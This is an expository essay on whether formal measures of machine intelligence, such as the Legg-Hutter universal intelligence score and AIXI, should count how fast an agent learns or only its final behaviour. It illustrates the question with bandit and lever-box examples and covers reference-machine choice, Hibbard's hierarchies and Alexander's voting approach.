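# Should a measure of intelligence depend on how an agent learned, or only on how well it behaves?

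## Agents, rewards and three meanings of "learning history"

A formal definition of intelligence is a rule that assigns a number to an agent, which is anything that acts and receives information in return, such as a person, a rat in a maze or a chess program. Researchers in artificial intelligence look for such rules because IQ tests rank people against other people and work poorly for machines, whose senses, speed and tasks may have little in common with human ones. The best-known rule, from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), adds up the reward an agent can expect to earn in every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

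Suppose two agents play a game equally well, but one took ten minutes to learn it and the other took ten years. Expert definitions differ on whether they are equally intelligent. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the psychologist R. J. Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in achieving what one wants in life, which seems to make the two agents equal. W. F. Dearborn defines it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, which favours the ten-minute learner. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) frames the problem in terms of work. Sunehag uses "grasp" to mean performance across different work budgets when the allowance of information stays the same. An agent with little grasp can still succeed through "grind", which takes a lot of work.

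A related dispute is over what the reward may include. An examiner who values fast learning could add a bonus for it, and the reward would then depend on how fast the agent learned as well as how well it played. A minimality requirement rules out such extras by limiting the reward to what the goal needs, but it doesn't settle whether fast learning can be part of the goal.

### Basic terms

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a guessing game. A machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. Each guess is an action, the way the coins land is an observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. The history is the record of actions, observations and rewards so far, such as "guessed one head, saw two,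 won nothing".

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the odds of each action, for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess one head until two heads have come up five times running, then guess two". The value of a policy is the total reward an agent would earn on average by following it in a given environment. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so over ten rounds always guessing one head has a value of $5 and always guessing zero has a value of $2.50.

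Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the environment from the start. If both coins have heads on both sides, a player who guesses one head three times and then switches to two heads wins $7 out of a possible $10, so the regret is $3. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) defines regret this way for the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers, or "arms", without knowing which gives the most reward.

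A functional is a rule that takes in a whole function or process and returns a single number. A yearly average, for example, turns a whole temperature curve into one number. A reward functional turns what happens in an environment into reward, such as one dollar for a correct guess in the coin game. A goal-functional gives an agent one number for how well it meets a goal. It may also take in the agent's learning trajectory, the path by which its behaviour improves. In the coin game, one goal-functional would be total winnings over ten rounds, and another would be the number of rounds a player needs to notice a bias.

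Legg and Hutter use two ideas from the theory of computation to combine scores from infinitely many environments. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that makes such a machine print it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them all, while a long irregular string of ones and zeros usually has no program much shorter than itself. Swapping one universal machine for another adds at most a fixed number of bits to the complexity, the length of the program that lets the second machine imitate the first. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments whose descriptions have lower complexity, so a simple coin game counts for more than chess. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the Legg–Hutter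 score is a definition of intelligence that practical tests can only approximate.

### Three things called learning history

An agent's "learning history" can mean any of three things, and whether it should count in a measure of intelligence can depend on the meaning.

One meaning is learning during the test. Suppose a player begins the coin game by guessing one head, keeps count, and moves to two when the coins look biased. The player learns, but the policy never changes, because it already lists what to do after every possible record of play. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, make the same point with a single function that behaves one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further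 and see no real difference between an agent and a policy. They prove that one can redescribe any agent as searching through a set of other policies and switching between them as experience comes in. Infinitely many such sets work for each agent, so its behaviour alone does not pick out a single description of what it learned. Under any of these descriptions, the value of the policy already reflects every reward the agent misses while it learns during the test.

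Some papers use "policy" more narrowly. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use the word only for a rule that maps the agent's summary of its present situation to an action. A separate "learning rule" picks a policy for each history, so learning is not part of the policy. The difference is in terminology, since the learning rule and the policies it picks together form a single rule that maps histories to actions.

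"Learning history" can also mean the training an agent had before the test. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), a survey of systems that learn how to learn, gives the example of a racing program. In training, the program drives on tracks of varying slipperiness and learns how to read the screen, when to brake and how to steer. On a new track, it only has to find out how slippery the surface is. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a real system of this kind. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), it trained on automatically generated tasks, with up to six attempts at each and a memory that carried over from one attempt to the next. It could then adapt within a few attempts to tasks outside its training set.

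Someone who watched only the test would see a fast learner. The test's history begins with the first test action, so earlier training affects the score only through the policy it produced. If, before the test, one agent trained for ten minutes and the other for ten years, and they ended up with the same policy, any score that depends only on the policy will be the same for both.

Psychologists face a version of this problem. Most standard intelligence tests are what Legg and Hutter call static. They measure what a person knows and can solve at the time, so they may underrate someone who learns well but had little schooling. In a dynamic test, the examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each and observes how the person adapts, so some of the learning happens during the test. The examiner therefore partly chooses where training ends and testing begins. Bowling and Elelimy reject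 this boundary for agents that never stop learning, writing that "all past experience is training, and all future experience is testing."

Finally, the phrase can refer to changes inside the agent, such as new contents in its memory or new settings of the weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Hoppmann and Scholz describe some systems that adapt to a new task by adjusting their weights and others that rely on memory. Two such systems could in principle make the same choices at every step through quite different internal processes. Abel and colleagues define learning by how it shows in behaviour and leave the mechanism aside. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined both. On a set of prediction and bandit tasks, they compared trained networks with agents that follow the mathematically best strategy for learning.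 The two behaved alike. Each kind of system could also approximately simulate the other's computation, which matching behaviour alone would not have established.

### Optimal for whom?

"Optimal behaviour" means the policy with the highest value, but the best policy depends on what the agent knows at the start. As *VariBAD* (2019) points out, an agent that knows its environment could in theory work out the best policy without taking any actions. An agent in an unknown environment has to use some of its actions to find out what brings reward. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it balances this exploration against collecting reward as well as possible, given the agent's initial beliefs about which environments are likely.

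The Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less early on than one that already knows the environment. In Hoppmann and Scholz's racing example, a Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times to feel how slippery the track is, so it finishes the first race more slowly than a driver who already knew. The Bayes-optimal driver's regret is above zero although it has made no mistake. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, also has to discover its environment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as highly uncertain at first about how the environment works and about the rewards. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, accept that an intelligent agent may therefore not be the best one in any specific environment, particularly before it has had time to learn.

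### A box with two levers

In a small example, an agent gets ten pulls on a box with a left and a right lever. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and each is equally likely to be the one that gives 1. The agent knows these rules but not which lever is which.

The quick learner pulls the left lever first. If that pull is rewarded, it stays there and earns 10; if not, it switches and earns 9, so its average is 9.5. No agent that has to discover the rewarding lever can do better on average, because the first pull has an expected reward of 0.5 and the other nine can earn at most 9. The quick learner is therefore Bayes-optimal, although an agent that already knew which lever was rewarding would earn 10.

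The slow learner alternates left, right, left, right, and then stays with the lever that paid. It earns 2 from the first four pulls and 6 from the rest, for a total of 8 in either box. After its first pull it has all the information the quick learner has, but it doesn't act on it until the fifth pull.

The fixed agent always pulls left. It earns 10 or 0, an average of 5.

| Agent | Average total reward | Average regret | Average reward per pull after the fourth |
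|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed agent | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

Total reward and regret rank the learners in the same order, because regret here is ten minus total reward. *A Framework for Fair Evaluation of Variance-Aware Bandit Algorithms* (2025) states that, in bandit problems generally, maximising total reward is equivalent to minimising regret. The two learners tie in the last column. From the fifth pull onward nobody could tell them apart by watching, which makes this a small case of the ten-minutes-and-ten-years question. An examiner who uses that column in effect treats the first four pulls as training and starts the test at the fifth.

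When the left lever happens to pay, the fixed agent earns 10 and beats the slow learner's 8. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) note in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that always pulling the same arm is sometimes optimal by chance. Averaging over both versions of the box removes this luck, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls regret averaged in this way Bayesian regret.

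Which column matters more depends on the consequences of the early pulls. Bubeck and colleagues contrast two kinds of trial. When doctors test treatments for a severe disease, every wrong choice harms a patient, so all the pulls should count. A cosmetics firm, by contrast, tests several formulas before it sells any, and cares about the quality of the cream it finally sells.

The two-lever box is unusually easy because a single pull shows which lever is better, so the quick learner can lead or tie in every column. Levers that give random rewards are harder. For three or more such levers with different odds, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the regret an agent guarantees over the whole trial, the larger the error it must risk in its final choice. To make the final error shrink as fast as possible, the agent should give every lever a steady share of the pulls, but to keep total regret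 low, it should pull the inferior levers far less often, only in proportion to the logarithm of the trial's length.

Rankings can also reverse. In an example from Legg and Hutter's 2006 report, an agent chooses between 0 and 1 at each step and receives its choice as its reward. One agent always chooses at random. Another picks 0 for the first 100 steps, then 1 up to step 5,000, and then chooses at random. The random agent does better in the short term and the other does better in the medium term, but they are equally successful in the long run.

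There are four main positions on what the score should be. Legg and Hutter count all the reward an agent earns, so the slow learner's two lost pulls permanently lower its score. A second position counts only an agent's final behaviour and rates the two learners equal. A third scores learning speed, measured as the skill an agent gains for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) derives a minimal reward from the environment and measures competence and learning efficiency separately.

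## Legg and Hutter: count all reward, including what is lost while learning

Legg and Hutter start from psychologists' definitions of intelligence and look for common features. The definitions all describe an individual interacting with its surroundings. Most refer to some kind of success, which implies a goal, and many stress learning or adapting, which implies that the individual doesn't fully know its surroundings in advance. They combine these features by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or planning. Legg and Hutter treat these as capacities that help an agent reach its goals, and intelligence as the effect of whichever capacities the agent uses.

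### Building the formula

The formal version needs a way to give an agent a goal. Legg and Hutter cannot assume that every machine understands language, so they use reward, as an animal trainer uses food. The agent's aim is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. If the environment rewards checkmate, the goal is to win at chess. As animal researchers know, a low score under this method may mean either that the agent cannot solve the task or that it has not yet worked out what the task is.

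Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on how many cycles are counted, where a cycle is one round of action, observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a "settler" (the names are added here) quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. An "explorer" spends 80 cycles trying things out, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the settler has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer's total catches up at about cycle 640 and stays higher from then on.

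Which of them did better depends on how much weight later rewards get. A common method, discounting, multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks with its distance in time. With a factor of 0.95 per cycle, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred away. An agent that maximises reward discounted at this rate plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Any fixed rate limits planning in this way, and some tasks need longer plans. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Each discount rate would also give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted just one. They considered a discount under which an agent plans about as far ahead as it has already lived, but chose something simpler.

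Legg and Hutter solve this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite without a discount rate, and the timing of rewards can differ between environments. One might offer half its reward in the first cycle and a quarter in the next, while another offers nothing for a thousand cycles. The two-lever box fits the rule if a winning pull gives 0.1 instead of 1, so ten winning pulls add up to 1.

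Legg and Hutter admit every environment of this kind that a computer can simulate. An environment may involve chance, as long as a program can compute the odds. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. An environment μ gets the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand and one of 20 bits about one in a million. The formula is:

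**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

Here π is the agent's policy, V(π, μ) is its value in environment μ, and Σ is the sum over all admitted environments. Legg and Hutter call the resulting score, Υ (upsilon), universal intelligence.

In this sum, the box with a rewarding left lever and the box with a rewarding right lever are separate environments. Suppose each has a complexity of 20 bits. The quick learner earns 1 in one box and 0.9 in the other, so the two boxes add 1.9 × 2^(−20) to its score. They add 1.6 × 2^(−20) to the slow learner's score and 1 × 2^(−20) to the fixed agent's.

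The weights keep the sum finite. They are also larger for simpler environments, so agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, gain on average. People use the same principle when an IQ test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 and they give the expected answer, 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those numbers and gives 58.

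Noticing a pattern does not always increase an agent's reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says "yes" to any of the first twelve notes wins that note, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

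Complexity here describes the whole environment, which may be much more intricate than the task. For example, an environment with a very rich structure is complex, but if it gives full reward whatever the agent does, it is also as easy as possible.

### Why the formula has no term for learning

The reward an agent misses while it learns already lowers the value of its policy, so slow learning reduces the score without a separate penalty. In the pair of boxes, the slow learner scores 1.6 instead of 1.9 because of its delay.

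Legg and Hutter reach this treatment through a definition by the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns fast but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. In their view, the disagreement over this question is about time scale. Solving a hard problem at once shows experience, and solving it in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might be enough. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

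Experience counts for more under the formula than in that passage. An agent that starts with the right answers built in collects reward from the first cycle, as if it had learned them instantly. This advantage is limited because the formula sums over many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very high value in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. A version of the learner that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, because it can learn patterns such as "alternate between up and down".

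Slow learning lowers an agent's score more in some environments than in others. In the environment that rewards alternating, the available reward halves with every cycle, so an agent that earns nothing in the first ten cycles has missed more than 99% of it. In an environment that offers no reward before cycle 1,000, an agent loses no reward by exploring harmlessly for ten cycles. How much later performance it takes to make up for slow learning therefore depends on when environments give their rewards and on how much weight those environments have in the score.

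The score reflects how much experience an agent needs, which Legg and Hutter call data efficiency, but not how much computing it does. They regard limits on computing resources as "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence: superfluous if reality imposes them anyway, and wrong if a new kind of computer could remove them, because the immensely powerful machines that followed would still be intelligent. They add that nobody would consider a rat with human-level learning more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their score therefore does not capture Sunehag's distinction between grasp and grind, except where extra work changes what the agent does.

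Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", meaning it defines intelligence only by what passes between the agent and its environment. Changes inside the agent count only if they alter its behaviour, and they accept that even an enormous table of ready-made answers could earn a high score.

### AIXI and the order relation

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers the futures that could follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It gets no bonus for exploring. As *From AGI to ASI* explains, AIXI tries something unfamiliar when the information is likely to increase later reward, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough. No computer can run AIXI, because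 that would require computing Kolmogorov complexity.

AIXI has the highest weighted average reward across environments, but a specialized agent can beat it in a particular environment. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, says that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. AIXI would have to learn on the road much of what engineers have already built into Google's car. The car's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

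The score grew out of an earlier definition that compares policies without giving them numbers. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a policy p is at least as intelligent as another policy p′ under this condition:

**V(p, h) ≥ V(p′, h) for every possible history h**

V(p, h) is p's expected future reward after history h, averaged over the environments that fit that history, with simpler ones again given more weight. The condition must hold for every cycle and every history, including histories that p would never produce itself. For those, Hutter takes the past actions as given and lets p choose from the present cycle onward, as a chess player might take over someone else's game. Under this condition, AIXI is at least as intelligent as every other policy.

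This order relation can leave two policies unranked. This happens with the slow learner and the fixed agent in the two-lever box if the two versions are equally likely and each winning pull earns the original reward of 1. Before the first pull, the slow learner expects 8 and the fixed agent 5. If the first pull of the left lever then wins, the fixed agent expects 9 from the remaining pulls and the slow learner only 7, because it will still try the right lever twice. Each policy is ahead after some history, so neither is at least as intelligent as the other. The Legg–Hutter method adds up the totals and puts the slow learner ahead. Hutter left open how useful the relation would be for ranking practical policies of middling intelligence.

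Hutter's order relation can also distinguish policies that have the same Legg–Hutter score. Suppose two policies differ only after histories that neither would ever produce. They earn the same reward in every environment, so their scores are equal, but the order relation also compares them after those histories. Neither definition depends on how an agent acquired its policy.

### Approximating the score with random programs

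In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the formula into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. Each environment is a random program in BF, a tiny programming language with eight commands, plus a ninth that Legg and Veness added to produce random symbols. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle, and about 90% stayed within the limit.

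When programs are generated at random, a long program is less likely to come up than a short one. Simple environments therefore appear more often, which gives them more weight without anyone having to compute their Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Veness also ran each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

They tested six agents. At the longest test length, 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents finished in the order they expected, from lowest to highest:

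| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Acts at random; scores 0 |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but passes each new result back over several earlier steps |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) and also adjusts its own learning rate |
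| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Each result used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing. In shorter tests the learning agents scored lower because they had less time to learn. MC-AIXI lost its place at the top, but the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's complex model of the world is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. Their first attempts to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short tests failed.

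MC-AIXI's results resemble those of the explorer that overtakes the settler at cycle 640. Legg and Veness gave every cycle in a test equal weight, because discounting would have given the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has usually learned the most. Under equal weighting, the length of the test determines how much early mistakes matter. In a two-lever box with ten pulls, the slow learner earns 84% as much as the quick learner. With 100,000 pulls it would earn more than 99.99% as much. A very long test therefore comes close to measuring only final behaviour, while learning speed can decide the ranking in a short one. An examiner who wants to count all the reward also has to fix the length of the test or the timing of the rewards.

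Legg and Veness also varied MC-AIXI's own settings in tests of 50,000 cycles. Its score rose steadily as it simulated more possible futures, so extra computing affected the result by improving its actions. Letting it consider more of the recent past seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight. They suspect that a longer memory may help only in longer tests, which give the agent time to learn to use it.

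The general pattern held when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the program's tape, swapped the positions of reward and observation, or raised the computing limit. They tried only one language, BF, and describe it as a single data point. They also did not test people. In a related experiment they discuss, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found that people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in small environments with three to nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns in those environments suited algorithms better than humans.

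### The choice of universal machine

Switching to another universal machine can change an environment's complexity by only a limited number of bits, but each bit halves or doubles the environment's weight. A difference of 20 bits can therefore change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, and they suggested limiting the machine's own complexity.

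The two-lever box shows how such a change can reverse a ranking. When both versions of the box have equal weight, the slow learner scores 8 and the fixed agent 5. If the version with a rewarding left lever has more than 80% of the weight, the fixed agent scores higher.

Hibbard proved in 2009, and restates in his book, that this can happen with any environment. An examiner can pick one environment and find a universal machine under which every agent's score is almost exactly half the agent's value in that environment. All the other environments together make almost no difference. For example, if the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks near the top.

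The effect on AIXI is more surprising. It comes from environments where one action has permanent consequences. Hutter describes two, in each of which one first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the other leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The two environments differ only in which action leads where, and an agent can't find this out before choosing. Hutter says we shouldn't blame anyone too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. He considers counting hell as one mistake instead of as the loss of all later reward, an idea related to asymptotic optimality. If both environments have the same weight in the Legg–Hutter sum, every agent gets the same total from the pair. If the weights differ, an agent that happens to choose correctly in the heavier environment scores higher.

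Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use such traps to show how badly AIXI can do. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the reward drops to 0 forever. They then choose a universal machine that gives this trap almost all the weight, say 99%, and gives the rest to the usual mixture.

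An AIXI built on this machine starts out believing that disobedience probably leads to hell. Obeying never changes this belief, because an obedient agent sees the same things whether or not the trap exists. If future reward can range from 0 to 1, departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most about 0.01. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects more reward than that from doing nothing. Leike and Hutter call these initial beliefs a "dogmatic prior".

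They conclude that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible Legg–Hutter score when the score is based on an ordinary machine. An ordinary AIXI can also score almost as badly as possible if the examiner uses a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell. A suitable choice of machine can also bring any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some machine gives all policies the same score, because it scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that no choice makes a difference on average.

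These results weaken the claim that the formula automatically rewards learning. Slow learning lowers the score only in environments where learning brings reward, and some machines give most of the weight to environments where any attempt to explore is fatal. An agent that never learns can then score close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the dogmatic machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that examiners could use instead. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who rated universal machines by how easily other machines could imitate them and looked for stable ratings. He proved that none exist. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This would not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, which needs only about 7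 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. The program an ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one is also short, because its length depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, and "do nothing" is short. The proposal also doesn't settle which machine should be the standard.

The experiments by Legg and Veness are somewhat reassuring, since a simple machine chosen without much searching ranked ordinary agents sensibly, and small changes to it did little harm. These results are consistent with the theorems, which prove that bad machines exist but not how often an examiner would choose one by accident. Because of the theorems, though, we can't call AIXI the most intelligent agent without naming a machine. Leike and Hutter themselves conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

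### Should simple environments count for more?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the weights whichever reference machine is used. They find "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They point out that the universe contains both simplicity and complexity, since particles combine into galaxies and cells into mammals. They accept that simplicity can matter in machine learning for practical reasons, such as saving computation, but this does not make a simple description of the world more likely to be true.

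Part of the weighting is unavoidable, because every environment beyond some level of complexity must have a tiny weight. Infinitely many positive weights can add up to a finite total only if all but a finite number of them are tiny, and only finitely many environments are simpler than any given level. Legg and Hutter also rely on unequal weights to answer critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Learning would then be pointless, because for every environment in which a pattern continues there would be another in which it breaks, so a measure that ranks learners has to favour some environments. Neither argument shows that each extra bit should halve the weight, so the objection from Dominitz and Manski still applies to the particular weights in the formula.

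Their alternative comes from decision theory, which studies how to choose without knowing the true state of the world. The decision maker lists the possible states, rules out any action that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse, and then uses one of several rules to choose among the rest. A Bayesian rule gives each state a probability and maximises the average result. Dominitz and Manski point out that the Legg–Hutter formula has this form. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case, and the minimax-regret rule picks the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. In decision theory, none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others.

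Applied to the two-lever box, with a reward of 1 per winning pull, the rules give these results:

| Agent | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% weight on left | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Slow learner | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Fixed agent | 5 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The quick learner ranks first under every rule. The order of the slow learner and the fixed agent changes with the weights, but in the last two columns, which use no weights, the slow learner always ranks higher.

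But these rules cannot replace the weights in the Legg–Hutter formula. One computable environment never gives any reward, so every agent's worst case is 0. For every agent, there are also environments that give full reward for a long opening sequence of actions the agent is very unlikely to produce, and nothing otherwise. Every agent's largest regret can therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum, so all agents tie. Anyone who wants to do without weights has to shorten the list of environments.

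Dominitz and Manski judge intelligence by how a decision maker draws up that list, which they think should be a realistic set of possibilities. A set that is too small reflects what they call "incredible certitude", and one that is too large ignores credible information. The fixed agent makes the first mistake, because it behaves as if only the left lever could give a reward. An agent that kept checking both levers forever, in case they had switched, would make the second, because it would be ignoring rules it already knew. Dominitz and Manski admit that their account replaces the vagueness of "intelligent" with that of "realistic" and "credible", and they offer no score for ranking agents. They also assess which possibilities the decision maker takes seriously, whereas Legg and Hutter's examiner chooses the environments and lets the agent believe anything as long as it earns reward.

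### Comparing AIXI with trained models

Legg, Hutter and colleagues at Google DeepMind return to the measure in *From AGI to ASI*. They use it as a background scale, a use they describe as "not literal", and don't calculate any scores. Human-level artificial general intelligence, which they define as roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, is one point on the scale. Superintelligence, which outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, is much higher, and AIXI is at the upper end. Because the scale is continuous, they see no need for exact thresholds.

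They also address the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to building systems that are useful in this one. They consider limiting the tasks to those that interest humans now or will in the future. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so giving them less weight would be less disruptive. They accept that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training on as much data as possible from interesting sources may solve this.

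Their most relevant point about learning is that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, because AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts without experience. Both should be judged on average reward over a whole lifetime. A finished language model has already absorbed its training data, so they would compare it with an AIXI that had received the same data.

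Practical tests raise the same issue. Legg and Hutter note that an examiner who works through environments from the shortest program to the longest must reset the agent after each one, or it could learn the order of the test. Legg and Veness mention letting agents train on sample environments before the test. They expect this training would give very powerful agents such as AIXI a high score on any machine. The formula works with either procedure because it applies to whatever policy the agent has when the test begins. The ten-year learner's slow progress therefore lowers its score only if the test begins before the agent has finished learning.

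## Scoring only the behaviour an agent ends up with

A second position excludes the learning period from the score, even when the agent learns during the test. On this view, intelligence is a lasting trait, and an agent's first moves in an unfamiliar environment are poor evidence of it. In the two-lever box, the quick learner's first pull fails half the time by chance. Someone new to a card game may lose the early hands only because nobody has explained the rules.

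Adding up all of an agent's reward can give its early moves a lot of influence on the score. Hibbard points out that, whichever universal machine the examiner uses, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of the Legg–Hutter score. A few lucky early choices in those environments can give an agent a lead that a more capable agent cannot make up in harder environments, because those have so little weight.

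*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a more extreme example for scores that discount later reward. An agent could memorise what AIXI, the top scorer under the Legg–Hutter measure, would do in every situation during the first k steps, and then repeat a single action forever, whatever happens. If k is large enough, this agent scores almost as well as AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, k = 200 is enough, because all later steps together make up less than 0.01% of the total weight.

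Hard environments also take longer to learn. Hibbard notes that if every environment weights time the same way, even the best agents will earn almost no reward in sufficiently complex ones, because the heavily weighted steps are over before the agents have learned what to do. A score based on final behaviour would still credit them for mastering those environments.

### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

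*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) adapted the Legg–Hutter measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory. Hibbard proved a "no free lunch" result for this version, which led him to look for a less abstract measure. *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a hierarchy of increasingly difficult sets of environments. An agent's intelligence is the position of the most difficult set it can pass. Easy environments count for more than difficult ones under the Legg–Hutter measure, but in the hierarchy they only help an agent reach the first levels.

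The environments are opponents, called evaders, in a prediction game. In each round the evader picks 0 or 1, and the agent, called the predictor, guesses which. The evader can use the predictor's past guesses to try to make the next guess wrong. The predictor beats an evader if, from some round onward, all its guesses are right. An evader that alternates between 0 and 1 therefore loses to any predictor that eventually learns the pattern, however many rounds that takes.

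No predictor can beat every evader, because an evader with enough computing time could simulate the predictor and always pick the symbol it didn't predict. Hibbard therefore grades evaders by how quickly their running time grows as the game goes on. To reach a given level, a predictor must beat every evader whose running time stays within that level's limit.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021), which Hibbard wrote with Samuel Alexander, separates this into two ideas. The first is to measure a predictor by how fast the running times of the opponents it defeats grow. The second is Hibbard's particular way of measuring that growth, which the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary". Other ways to measure it include Big-O notation, which sorts functions into broad classes such as linear and quadratic, and the hyperreal and surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities. With all of these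 methods, a predictor's score depends on which opponents it defeats, not on how many rounds it needs to beat them.

Hibbard's version of the measure for finite state machines partly accounts for speed, because it includes the number of time steps an agent takes to pass.

### Letting environments vote

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares the intelligence of two agents without giving either a number. He treats environments as voters, each voting for the agent that earns more total reward in it, or for a tie if they earn the same. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 doesn't change the task.

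Counting the votes is difficult because there are infinitely many voters. If one agent wins in all the even-numbered environments and the other in all the odd-numbered ones, neither has a majority. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that count as winning blocs. The list has to follow four rules:

- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- Any set that contains a winning bloc is also a winning bloc.
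- The environments that two winning blocs have in common form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

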